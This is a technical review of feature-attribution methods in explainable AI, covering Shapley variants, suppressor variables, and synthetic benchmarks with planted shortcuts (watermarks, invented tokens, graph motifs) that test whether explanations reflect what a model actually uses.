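$do(S)$ means that someone sets the features in $S$ in the world, which cuts them off from their usual causes. If someone sets the patient's glucose to 135, the reading no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing what the patient ate doesn't help predict diabetes, and breakfast gets a score of zero. When glucose is the feature under study and breakfast is the context, setting breakfast is equivalent to observing it, because nothing else in the example causes breakfast. Glucose therefore gets credit for how informative it is once we know what the patient ate. Breakfast still improves the prediction by making the glucose reading easier to interpret, but glucose gets the credit for that improvement.

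In a more complicated simulation, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index appear to lower the risk of diabetes, and cc-Shapley values reversed this. But the method requires the causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, and experts rarely know it completely. It also assumes that there are no hidden common causes. It fits two models for every feature in every context, and with 20 features, each feature has 524,288 contexts. Pixels are unsuitable as features because a pixel in one photograph has no fixed relation to the same pixel in another.

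The scores also describe the label, not the output of a particular classifier. Two classifiers trained on the same patients would have the same cc-Shapley values even if only one used breakfast. When Martin and Haufe tried an existing causal variant of Shapley values that does use the model's output, it again gave breakfast a negative score.

### Interactions look like suppressors

A simpler way to give suppressors zero would be to score each feature by itself, using only how much it changes the expected label. This guarantees the statistical association property, but it misses interactions. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent and equally likely to be −1 or +1, and let the label be $Y=X_1X_2$, which is XOR. Then

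$$E[Y\mid X_1]-E[Y]=X_1E[X_2]-0=0,$$

and the same holds for $X_2$. Each feature gets a score of zero, though together they determine the label. Once we know $X_2$, learning $X_1$ changes the expected label from 0 to $X_1X_2$, so the Shapley value of each feature is $\tfrac12X_1X_2$. (Martin and Haufe state this example with the values 0 and 1. The product is then 1 only if both features are 1, and the single-feature scores are not zero.)

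Read literally, the property requires a score of zero for both inputs of XOR, which leaves a perfect classifier with no important features. Haufe and colleagues want explanations to help scientists discover diseases that depend on a combination of genes, but if none of the genes is informative by itself, a method with the property could not credit any of them. PatternLocal credits the two interacting features in its XOR example, and cc-Shapley credits both inputs of XOR, so neither method has the property in general. Martin and Haufe prove that cc-Shapley has it when every independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the causal graph. XOR breaks this condition because both inputs affect the label but each is independent of it.

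The data alone can't support a version of the property that allows interactions but still excludes suppressors. Suppose that $Y$ is one bit of a secret message, $X_2$ is a random key, and $X_1=X_2Y$ is the coded message. Multiplying the coded message by the key recovers the original, so $Y=X_1X_2$. The four possible combinations of values are the same as in the lamp with two switches, and equally likely. But here the key is a suppressor, because it doesn't affect the message and helps recover it only by undoing its own effect on the coded version.

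A classifier that learned to decode the message could be identical to one that learned to predict whether the lamp is on. cc-Shapley gives the two switches equal credit when it uses the lamp's causal graph, but when it uses the message's graph, it gives credit to the coded message and none to the key. Changing the key in the classifier's input would still reverse the output every time.

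## What have synthetic datasets shown about explanation methods?

Even when people agree on what a correct explanation would be, ordinary datasets can't be used to check whether a method produces one. Researchers have therefore built datasets in which they decide which features matter, trained classifiers on them, and checked whether the attribution scores pick out those features. The methods often find a planted feature, but several also highlight it in classifiers that never learned to use it.

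### Why real data can't score an explanation

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues applied several attribution methods to the same classifier and the same sentence from a film review. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, and another gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names wouldn't know which method to believe. To decide, the developer would have to know how much the classifier relies on "eastwood", which is what the methods were supposed to reveal.

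One substitute is to ask whether an explanation looks sensible to people. Zhou and colleagues object that a classifier can reach the same answer as a doctor from different evidence, so the correct heatmap may mark a watermark instead of the tumour. They also mention SmoothGrad, whose designers presented it as an improvement on the plain gradient because its heatmaps are less noisy, though nobody has shown that a correct heatmap should be smooth. Other substitutes measure how the output changes after removing the highly ranked features, which has the problems described earlier. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that counted more than 400 such measures.

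Supporters of attribution methods often cite as a success a 2019 study that applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to a classifier that recognised horses. LRP passes a network's output backwards through its layers and divides it among the inputs. The heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was in fact more common in one class. The study doesn't show whether LRP would also have highlighted a watermark that was unrelated to the class.

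### Data generated from scratch

The most controlled design generates every image from a formula. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* uses

$$x=\lambda_1\,a\,y+\lambda_2\,d\,\rho+\lambda_3\,\eta,$$

where $x$ is the list of pixel values and $y$ is the label, −1 or +1. The pattern $a$ determines which pixels carry the label. The pattern $d$ is a distractor, whose strength $\rho$ varies at random from image to image, and $\eta$ is background noise. The three $\lambda$s set the proportions. Because the researchers choose $a$, they know exactly which pixels are associated with the label.

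A version with four pixels shows how the scoring works. Let $a=(1,1,0,0)$ and $d=(0,1,1,0)$, leave out the $\lambda$s, and give $\rho$ a variance of 1 and each pixel independent noise with a variance of 0.5. Pixel 1 then contains the label, pixel 2 the label and the distractor, pixel 3 only the distractor, and pixel 4 only noise. The best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

$$1 : 0.6 : -0.4 : 0.$$

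The classifier uses pixel 3 to remove part of the distractor from pixel 2, so pixel 3 is a suppressor. Only pixels 1 and 2 count as important in the benchmark, so a method that reports the weights makes an error on pixel 3.

Most of the methods the researchers tested, including LIME, SHAP and LRP, could not distinguish the label's pixels from suppressors. The benchmark scores methods by the statistical association property, so how bad this result is depends on the dispute in the previous section.

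XAI-TRIS (2024), a later benchmark from the same group, moved to nonlinear problems. According to *Feature salience*, many attributions in it resembled the output of an edge-detection filter, which marks where brightness changes sharply. This is harder to defend on either side of the dispute, because such a filter doesn't use the classifier at all.

### Two nonsense words

Results from artificial images may not carry over to real data, so other researchers start with real data and plant a shortcut in it. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022), a summary of the study by Bastings and others, describes one case. The researchers added two invented words, "zeroa" and "onea", to the vocabulary of the language model BERT and inserted both into copies of some film reviews. If "zeroa" came first, the label was 0 (negative), and if "onea" came first, it was 1 (positive), regardless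 of the rest of the review. So "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" was labeled negative. Some other reviews received only one of the words and kept their original label, so neither word was informative without the other.

Bastings and colleagues checked that their classifiers had learned the planted rules. On test sets in which every text contained a shortcut, the classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time, while classifiers trained on the original texts were right 50% of the time. The researchers then took each method's two highest-ranked words and counted how many were the planted ones. For BERT and the ordered pair, the results were:

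| Method | Share of planted words found |
|---|---|
| Gradient L2 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 |
| Gradient × input | 0.31 |

The reviews average about 20 words, so a random ranking would score roughly 0.09. The best and worst methods in the table both start from the gradient. BERT represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list. Gradient L2 treats that list as a vector and takes its length. Gradient × input multiplies each entry by the corresponding number for the word and adds up the products, so positive and negative terms can cancel.

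Most methods easily found single-word shortcuts, but pairs were harder to find. A method that worked for BERT did not always work for an older type of network, and LIME's results depended on which symbol it used to replace hidden words. Filippova and Ebert recommend Gradient L2 for checking BERT classifiers. Their test gives good reason to expect it to find a simple word shortcut that the classifier uses. But the scores come only from classifiers that use the planted words, so they can't show whether Gradient L2 would also highlight "zeroa" in a classifier that ignores it.

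### Informative articles and decoys

In one test, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels and then changed the articles ("a", "an" and "the") in one half of each review according to the label, using "the" for one class and "a" for the other. As decoys, they changed all the articles in the other half to a word chosen at random. The classifiers were right more than 97% of the time, which was possible only if they used the informative articles.

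These classifiers use attention, which computes a weight for each word and combines the words using these weights. People often read the weights as an explanation. In a simpler version without decoys, the articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention in the first classifier trained. With decoys, the researchers trained each classifier 11 times. When the informative articles were in the first half, they received 15.9% of the attention on average, but the standard deviation between runs was 25.7 percentage points. When they were in the second half, they received 12.0%, about the same as the decoys. A likely reason is that the network mixes information from neighbouring words before it computes the weights, so it can get an article's value from a different word.

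Rationale models, which select some words and then classify using only those, did better. Without decoys, nearly all selected the articles almost perfectly, but with decoys, some selected uninformative articles and missed informative ones.

Zhou and colleagues also tested heatmaps on the bird photographs described earlier, in which accurate networks had to rely on an alteration, so nearly all the credit should fall inside the altered region. SHAP came closest, placing an average of 69% of the credit inside regions that covered 40% of the image. A random heatmap would place 40% there. The methods detected a watermark more easily than its absence, although a network can use either as evidence.

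In another experiment, the researchers preserved each label with a probability $r$ of 0.5 or more, so that the original contents of the photographs kept some predictive value. For a perfect classifier, the Shapley formula then gives the alteration at least $1.5-r$ of the credit for the accuracy, which is all of it at $r=0.5$ and at least 70% at $r=0.8$. They trained 120 networks with different values of $r$. For watermarks, SHAP's scores clearly fell as $r$ rose, and the gradient's scores followed the predicted range on images with the watermark. The other types of alteration showed no such trend, even with SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

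### A tag that the user doesn't know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added what the previous tests lacked, which is a comparison with classifiers that don't use the planted feature. In one task, a network estimates a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers added a hospital tag to the training images of children before puberty. To verify that a network relied on the tag, they took test images that it had assigned to other stages, added the tag and computed

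$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(\text{prediction with tag}=\text{pre-puberty}\;\big|\;\text{prediction without tag}\neq\text{pre-puberty}\big).$$

This score is stricter than the one of the same name that Yang and colleagues used for rare patterns, because the predicted class has to change. If 90 of 100 images switch to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the tag. Networks trained without the tag counted as normal only if they scored below 0.1 for every class and every planted feature.

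The researchers then compared each heatmap with one that marks only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They did the same for photographs of dog breeds:

| Method | X-rays, network relies on tag | X-rays, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
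| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

A useful method would have high values in the first and third columns and low values in the other two. For the dog photographs, the columns hardly differ, and the plain gradient pointed to the tag slightly more clearly in networks that ignored it. The similarity measure may exaggerate the problem, because it also counts shared blank areas as similarity, and the expected heatmap is blank except at the tag. But the blank areas don't explain why the values are so similar for the two kinds of network.

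The methods did worse when the planted feature was a blurred background, which is hard to see. They also gave little warning when the images being explained contained no tag. For X-rays without the tag, the first three methods produced heatmaps with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 between the two kinds of network. This is weak similarity by the researchers' rule of thumb, so the heatmaps differed, but a user with only one network has nothing to compare its heatmaps with.

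Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew about possible shortcuts in advance. For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median answers were:

| Explanation shown | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
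| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how sensitive the classifier's output is to a concept in the network's internal activations. The user names the concept, such as "hospital tag", and illustrates it with example images. Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only participants who had TCAV and knew what to look for tended to reject the classifier. This limits the methods' practical value because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, someone who already suspects a tag can add it to some images and watch the predictions. Heatmaps helped least with shortcuts that nobody had thought of, where they would be most useful.

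### Cats, dogs and a watermark

In February 2026, *Feature salience* repeated the horse example under controlled conditions. The researchers took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three datasets. In the first, a translucent white watermark covered part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared in half of the pictures of each animal. The third had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks, a standard type for images, on each dataset and tested every network on all three. The table shows the chance that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat (AUROC, the AUC of earlier sections):

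| Watermarks in training | Tested with 80% / 20% | Tested with 50% / 50% | Tested with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 50% of both | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Only the first group of networks had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog. They did best when the sign was valid, and their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it wasn't. A classifier that used only the watermark would score 0.80 in the first column and 0.50 in the others, so these networks used the animals too.

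The researchers applied five attribution methods: integrated gradients, a related method called Gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP (LRP-ε and LRP-αβ), and deconvolution, which projects a network's activity back onto the image. They ignored the sign of each score and divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image. A ratio of 1 means the watermark's pixels are no more important than average. The watermark covers about 12% of the image, so a ratio of 2 means it has about 24% of the total importance.

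On test images without a watermark, the same region had ratios between 1.0 and 1.2. When the researchers added the watermark, the ratios rose to these averages:

| Method | Trained with 80% / 20% | Trained with 50% / 50% | Trained with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
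| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

Every method gave the watermark the most importance in the networks trained without watermarks. Across all the networks, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. The training data explained 8% to 31%, mostly because the networks trained without watermarks differed from the others. Between the first two groups, which differ in whether the watermark was informative, the training data explained only 2% to 3%. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

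An edge-detection filter gave the watermark a ratio of about 1.7. Someone who applied one of these methods to the first network would have found the shortcut, as in the horse example, but would also have reported one in the second network, which had nothing wrong with it.

### Inverted colours and lightness

To find out what the methods were responding to, the researchers reversed how the images encode brightness, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white. They trained new networks, which were as accurate as the old ones. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the ratio in all three groups. With integrated gradients, it lowered the ratio in the first two groups and made no visible difference in the third. LRP-αβ and deconvolution still gave the watermark more importance.

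A linear example, using integrated gradients with the usual baseline of zero, shows why the encoding matters. If a pixel has brightness 0.9 and weight 2, its score is $2\times0.9=1.8$. After the reversal, the same pixel has the value 0.1, and an equivalent network gives it the weight −2, so its score is −0.2. The network responds to brightness as before, but the score is nine times smaller in magnitude because a baseline of zero now means white instead of black. With a black baseline, the method explains how the picture differs from a black one, so brighter pixels get larger scores for the same weight. The default baseline is therefore part of the problem, because few users want to know how a picture differs from a black one.

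A second study used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of the whole image instead of adding a mark. In the confounded version, the researchers darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on it relied heavily on lightness, since their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness was no longer informative. A method that reflected this reliance should treat darkened and brightened images alike, because both changes were equally informative about the class. Four of the five methods instead gave the lightness values more importance in brightened images and less in darkened ones, whatever the network had learned. The fifth, Deconvolution, gave lightness more importance in both dark and bright images when lightness had been informative in training, and otherwise showed no noticeable difference.

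### How far the watermark result goes

*Feature salience* concludes that these scores depend mostly on how visually prominent a feature is in the test image, and little on the network. The results support this for a user who wants to know whether a mark is a shortcut. But parts of the experimental design may make the methods look less sensitive to the network than they are.

The researchers took the absolute values of the scores, which discarded the direction of the evidence. Suppose a network adds one watermark pixel and subtracts another of equal brightness. The pixels' effects on the output cancel out, and so do their scores, but the absolute values of those scores add up. A network that has learned to remove a watermark could work this way. If a network instead uses the watermark as a sign of a dog, its scores should add up to evidence for "dog". Summing the signed scores might therefore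 have separated the two groups better.

The comparison also assumes that the watermark should matter less to the other two groups, but the AUROC results suggest this is wrong for the networks trained without watermarks. Their AUROC was 0.90 on clean images, 0.87 when half of each class had a watermark and 0.85 when mostly dogs did. The larger drop in the last case suggests that, on average, the unfamiliar mark pushed the output towards "cat". These networks had never learned to use the watermark, but they responded to it, which counts as reliance under the definition in this report, so the high importance scores may be partly right. Comparing each network's output on the same image with and without the watermark would show how much the watermark affected it, but the study reports AUROC instead.

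The figure of 2% to 3% also understates the difference between the first two groups, because it combines images with and without watermarks, and the training data mainly affected the scores on images with them. With LRP-αβ, adding the watermark raised the ratio by 1.02 on average in the first group and by 0.72 in the second, a difference of about 40%. For integrated gradients, the difference was about 14%. The methods detected something about what the networks had learned, but an auditor could hardly use it, because a real project has no second network, identical except for a harmless watermark, for comparison.

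All five methods pass signals backwards through the network. The researchers used default settings, one type of network and prominent changes to the images. They did not test methods that hide part of an image and measure the output.

### Raising the shortcut rate from zero to 100%

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of that kind that scores concepts people can name, such as "smiling", instead of single pixels. A second network that matches text with images finds the 50 pictures that best show the concept and locates the relevant part of each, such as the mouth. The method hides that part and records how much the classifier's probability for a class falls. The score is the average fall divided by its standard deviation across the pictures.

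In their main test, Tokas and colleagues compared these scores with the effects of blacking out separately marked regions. On photographs of celebrities, the rank correlation was 0.42 to 0.62, depending on the network, against 0.19 to 0.32 for TCAV. This comparison favours the new method, because both its scores and the effects used as the reference come from hiding parts of images. They acknowledge this and ran another experiment to address it.

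They placed a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, in a fixed position in some of the training images. The share of images with a block rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and they trained a new classifier for each share. The more often the block appeared, the more the classifiers depended on it and the worse they did on images without it. The researchers averaged the size of each method's scores over 26 concepts for the celebrities and 103 for a collection of everyday scenes, leaving out the block itself. These averages should fall as the classifier stops using the real contents of the images:

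| Method | Celebrities | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| PCBM (ResNet-18) | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| PCBM (CLIP) | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| PCBM (SigLIP) | 0.66 | −0.63 |

The table gives the correlation between the average scores and the classifiers' remaining reliance on real content, so a good method should have a correlation close to 1. The paper describes the second quantity inconsistently, as accuracy on clean images in one place and as the gap between two accuracies in another, but both fall as reliance on the block grows. PCBM trains a simple model to imitate the classifier using concepts, then reads that model's weights. Only Hide and Seek gave a clear positive result on both datasets.

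This shows that an explanation can track changes in reliance, but not that the method would discover the block, because it scores only the concepts on a list and "coloured block" was not on it. The success is also less surprising than it looks in the table, because the method measures reliance almost directly. If a classifier no longer responds to faces, hiding a mouth has little effect on its output. A correlation across 11 classifiers also does not show whether the scores for particular concepts are right.

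### Removing parts of a bird

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared nine methods on three kinds of data, using the trained model to define the correct answer. For images, they used silhouettes of artificial birds made up of parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. The importance of a part $S_j$ is the change in the model's output when someone removes it:

$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j).$$

The training data included birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings was not a strange input for the classifier. The researchers turned the same silhouettes into time series by recording the distance from the centre of the bird to each point along its outline. Their table data had three features. They measured how well a method's scores overlapped with the correct ones, where 1 means perfect agreement:

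| Method | Images | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| T-SHAP (two versions) | – | 0.39 and 0.42 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.78 |

No method did well on all the data types it was tried on. KernelSHAP failed on time series, probably because it treated each of up to 1,251 points as a separate feature, and removing one point of an outline changes very little.

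A second measure for the images tests only whether a method ranks important pixels above random ones, with 0.5 as chance level. LIME scored 0.93 and KernelSHAP 0.85, while the gradient and integrated gradients scored 0.50 and 0.51. But LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the image into regions with an algorithm that doesn't use the classifier, and in a silhouette this step alone separates the bird from the background. LIME found the bird but not the parts of it that mattered, since its overlap score was the lowest of all six methods.

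The gradient's 0.98 on the table data also needs explaining. The label there is "yes" if

$$0.5\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right)+0.25\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right)+0.125\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)>0.6,$$

and each feature runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. To obtain the correct answer, the researchers lowered one feature by a single step. This is nearly the definition of a gradient, so the gradient method had a large advantage. Take the input $x_1=1$, $x_2=0.5$, $x_3=1$, for which the sum is about 0.80, and suppose the network's score follows the sum. Since the sine curve is flat at its peak, lowering $x_1$ or $x_3$ by one step changes almost nothing, and $x_2$ gets about 97% of the importance. But setting $x_1$ to zero would change the class, and setting $x_2$ to zero would not. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give $x_1$ about 62% of the credit. This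 benchmark would mark that as a serious error, although it correctly answers a different question.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

The studies of image heatmaps conflict less than they appear to. A method that highlights any bright, sharp mark will pass a test in which every classifier uses the mark, but fail one that includes classifiers that don't. This could explain why SHAP followed the watermark best in the bird photographs of Zhou and colleagues, while a related method could barely distinguish an informative watermark from a harmless one in *Feature salience*. In the bird photographs, SHAP also assigned the watermark more importance when it was more visible, even though the networks depended on it in every case. The false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found for hospital tags fit the same explanation.

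TCAV rarely raised a false alarm in the X-ray study, but it failed to track reliance in the experiment by Tokas and colleagues. One possible reason is that the X-ray study tested TCAV on the tag itself, in networks that relied on it either almost completely or hardly at all. The later experiment tested TCAV on dozens of real concepts and required the average to fall gradually. A method may be able to pass the first test but be too noisy for the second.

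The success of Hide and Seek and the failure of the five methods in *Feature salience* don't contradict each other, because neither study tested the other's methods. An obvious next experiment would be to hide the watermark in the cat and dog pictures and record the change in output, including its sign. The accuracy figures suggest that this would separate the three groups of networks. Hiding the mark should make "dog" less likely in the first group, make little difference on average in the second, and make "dog" slightly more likely in the third.

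Gradient L2's strong result on text still needs a control of this kind. Researchers could put "zeroa" and "onea" into reviews in random order, so that they carry no information, and check whether the method ranks them lower. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a "dry run" before explaining a real model. They would train a model that must use a known feature and check that their method finds it. The false alarms show that a dry run needs a second model, trained on data where the same feature is equally visible but useless. Developers should also add and remove the feature in that model's inputs to see whether its predictions change, because a model can respond to a feature that never helped it.

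## When is the known answer in a synthetic dataset also the model's answer?

The designer of a synthetic dataset knows which features determine the label, and many benchmarks treat those features as the correct explanation of any classifier trained on the data. Tortorella (2025) describes this as the usual way to evaluate methods that explain graph classifiers, using a dataset annotated with the correct explanations. But the annotation describes the data, so applying it to a trained classifier requires inferring that the classifier uses a feature because it correlates with the label. That inference often fails on real data.

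Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore distinguish between what we can call data ground truth and model ground truth. Data ground truth is the set of features that determine the label in the process that generated the data. Model ground truth is the set of features that influence a particular trained model, even if it learned the wrong rule. An explanation of the model should match the model ground truth. If a benchmark uses the data ground truth instead, a low score may mean either that the explanation method failed or that the model learned something unexpected. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that people who judge heatmaps by eye have the same difficulty.

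### A correct explanation with half marks

Suppose each image in a dataset consists of four squares. Squares 1 and 2 are both black in one class and both white in the other, while squares 3 and 4 have random colours. The designer's answer is that squares 1 and 2 matter equally. A trained network can classify every image using only square 1, and we assume that it does.

We can score an explanation by its overlap with the reference answer, which is the sum, over all squares, of the smaller of the two importance values. A perfect match scores 1.

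| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Squares 3 and 4 | Overlap with data ground truth | Overlap with model ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Explanation B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Explanation A is exactly right about the network but gets half marks on the benchmark. Explanation B gets full marks, though anyone could produce it without the network by computing each square's correlation with the label and scaling the results to add up to 1. Explanations can therefore score higher on a benchmark like this by assuming that the network uses whatever correlates with the label, which is the mistake explanation methods are supposed to prevent.

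### Houses and rings

Researchers who study graph networks noticed the problem early. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by lines, called edges, as atoms are joined by bonds in a molecule. In a common benchmark called BA2Motif, each graph is a random network with one of two small patterns attached, either a "house" (a square with a triangular roof, five nodes in all) or a ring of five nodes. The classifier has to tell which pattern is attached, and the benchmark's official explanation is the whole pattern.

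*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) objects to how researchers used benchmarks of this kind. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the reasons, and BA2Motif illustrates several of them.

One is redundancy. The random part of these graphs contains no loops, so only a graph with a house contains a triangle. A network can recognise the house from its roof and ignore the other two nodes. If it does, an explanation that highlights only the roof is correct but looks incomplete. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) notes that when several explanations are valid, comparing a method's output with only one of them can make the method look worse than it is.

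A network can also use the absence of a feature. It might predict "ring" by default and switch to "house" when it finds a triangle. In a graph with a ring, the known answer is the ring, but this network relies on there being no triangle. A method that scores only the nodes present can't show this.

Sometimes the network has learned only part of the rule. In the tabular data of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, for example, the third of three features has the smallest weight. If the inputs are spread evenly, a classifier could ignore that feature and still be right about 93% of the time. An explanation that gave the feature zero importance would be correct for that classifier but would contradict the formula that generated the labels. Their own network was more than 93% accurate, so it must have used the third feature at least a little.

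Faber and colleagues also warned that trivial methods can score well, for instance by highlighting a node's nearest neighbours. They still recommended synthetic data, because removing the supposedly important part of a real graph, the usual alternative, can miss patterns that substitute for each other, like the two smoke detectors earlier. They designed three new benchmarks to avoid these difficulties.

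Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) later repeated the warning in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, calling it incorrect to score an explanation against an answer the network does not rely on. *BAGEL* (2022), another graph benchmark, adds that it isn't always clear whether a model used the ground truth that researchers collected.

### Three accurate networks and two rules

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found a second rule that solves BA2Motif perfectly. The average node has exactly 2 edges in every graph with a ring and 2.08 in every graph with a house, because each graph has 25 nodes but those with a ring have 25 edges and those with a house have 26. A network can therefore tell the classes apart by counting edges, without recognising any shape. The same kind of rule solves two of the other three benchmarks they examined.

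They trained three types of network, called GESN, GIN and GC, and all three classified every graph correctly. They then applied two explanation methods, integrated gradients and CAM, and compared the results with two reference answers. One was the official pattern. The other was the set of nodes with more than three edges, which raise the average most. At most one of those nodes can belong to the house. The scores give the chance that a node in the reference answer ranks above a node outside it, so 0.5 is chance level:

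| Network | Integrated gradients, official answer | Integrated gradients, edge-count answer | CAM, official answer | CAM, edge-count answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.776 | 1.000 | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| GIN | 1.000 | 0.412 | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| GC | 0.893 | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.965 |

Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN counts edges and that integrated gradients explained it correctly. Someone who knew only the official answer would conclude instead that integrated gradients works well for GIN and rather badly for GESN.

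This is probably correct for GESN, since both methods agree, but the argument is partly circular because it uses explanations to find out which rule a network learned, then uses that rule to judge the explanations. In the other two benchmarks with a second rule, integrated gradients gave GIN a perfect score on the edge-count answer, while CAM matched the official one better. Fontanesi and colleagues suspect that gradients behave oddly there because the nodes carry no information of their own. A graph on which the two rules disagree would provide more direct evidence. For example, adding one edge between two distant nodes in the random part of a graph with a ring raises the average to 2.08 without creating a house. A network that counts edges should then classify the graph as "house".

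### Making everything else uninformative

One solution is to design the data so that no other feature helps predict the label. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds did not appear in training. Their networks were about 99% accurate. The background alone can't give better than chance accuracy, so the networks must have relied on the shapes.

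Domeniconi and colleagues call it "definitely an error" for an explanation to assign importance to the background, but the dataset's design doesn't guarantee this. A background that is independent of the label can still act as a suppressor, for example if a network subtracts the surrounding colour to make an outline stand out. A network also has to check the pixels inside the outline to tell an empty circle from a filled one, and in an empty circle those pixels are background. Filling them in would change the correct label.

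High accuracy also doesn't show which part of a shape a network uses. One corner may be enough to recognise a triangle. Domeniconi and colleagues score a heatmap by its cosine similarity to the reference, a measure that is 1 for a perfect match. If a network used only a third of the shape's pixels, a heatmap that correctly marked just those pixels, all equally, would score $\sqrt{1/3}\approx0.58$.

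The design also removes the correlation between objects and backgrounds found in real photographs. Domeniconi and colleagues mention birds that appear only in front of trees. The outline of the bird can't serve as the known answer in that case, because a network may use the trees.

### Taking birds apart

Another fix is to measure the model ground truth directly. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses generated cartoon birds with five removable parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The parts come in several versions, and the 50 species are a random selection from the 2,592 possible combinations. A part's importance is again the change in the network's output when the researchers remove that part.

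Hesse and colleagues included birds with missing parts among the 50,000 training images so that such birds would not be strange inputs. If the remaining parts fit several species, all of them count as correct labels. Hesse and colleagues can also remove background objects, and they count an object as unimportant if removing it lowers the score for the bird's species by less than 5%. This tests the assumption that Domeniconi and colleagues made about their backgrounds.

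Removing parts still doesn't identify a unique answer. The tail, wings and beak alone have 216 combinations, so we can expect about four in five species to have a combination that no other species has. Many birds are therefore recognisable from fewer than five parts. If a network can use either the beak or the wings, removing one at a time may make both seem unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that measuring parts one at a time assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, and that the real network may not work this way. With only five parts, though, a researcher could render all 32 combinations of kept and removed parts for a bird and measure the network's output for each.

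Another of their tests accepts any set of parts that is sufficient to identify the species, and compares the explanation with whichever set it matches best. This avoids penalising a method for naming one valid set instead of another, but it again judges the explanation by which parts identify the species in the data, rather than by which parts the network uses. If the network uses the beak and tail, an explanation that names the wings and tail could still get full marks.

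Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the removal method to silhouettes, time series and tables. They kept 47 of the 50 species because some looked identical without colour. For the time series, they removed the part before tracing the outline but kept the original bird's centre, which keeps the distances comparable. However, an outline without a wing may have fewer points, which would shift everything after the wing to an earlier position in the series. The measured effect would then include that shift as well as the loss of the wing.

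Measuring the model works even when the model is inaccurate. The time-series classifier had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 0.63. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that there is still a well-defined correct explanation of its behavior, and they are right, because even a bad classifier responds to some changes and not to others. A benchmark based on the data ground truth would be useless for this classifier.

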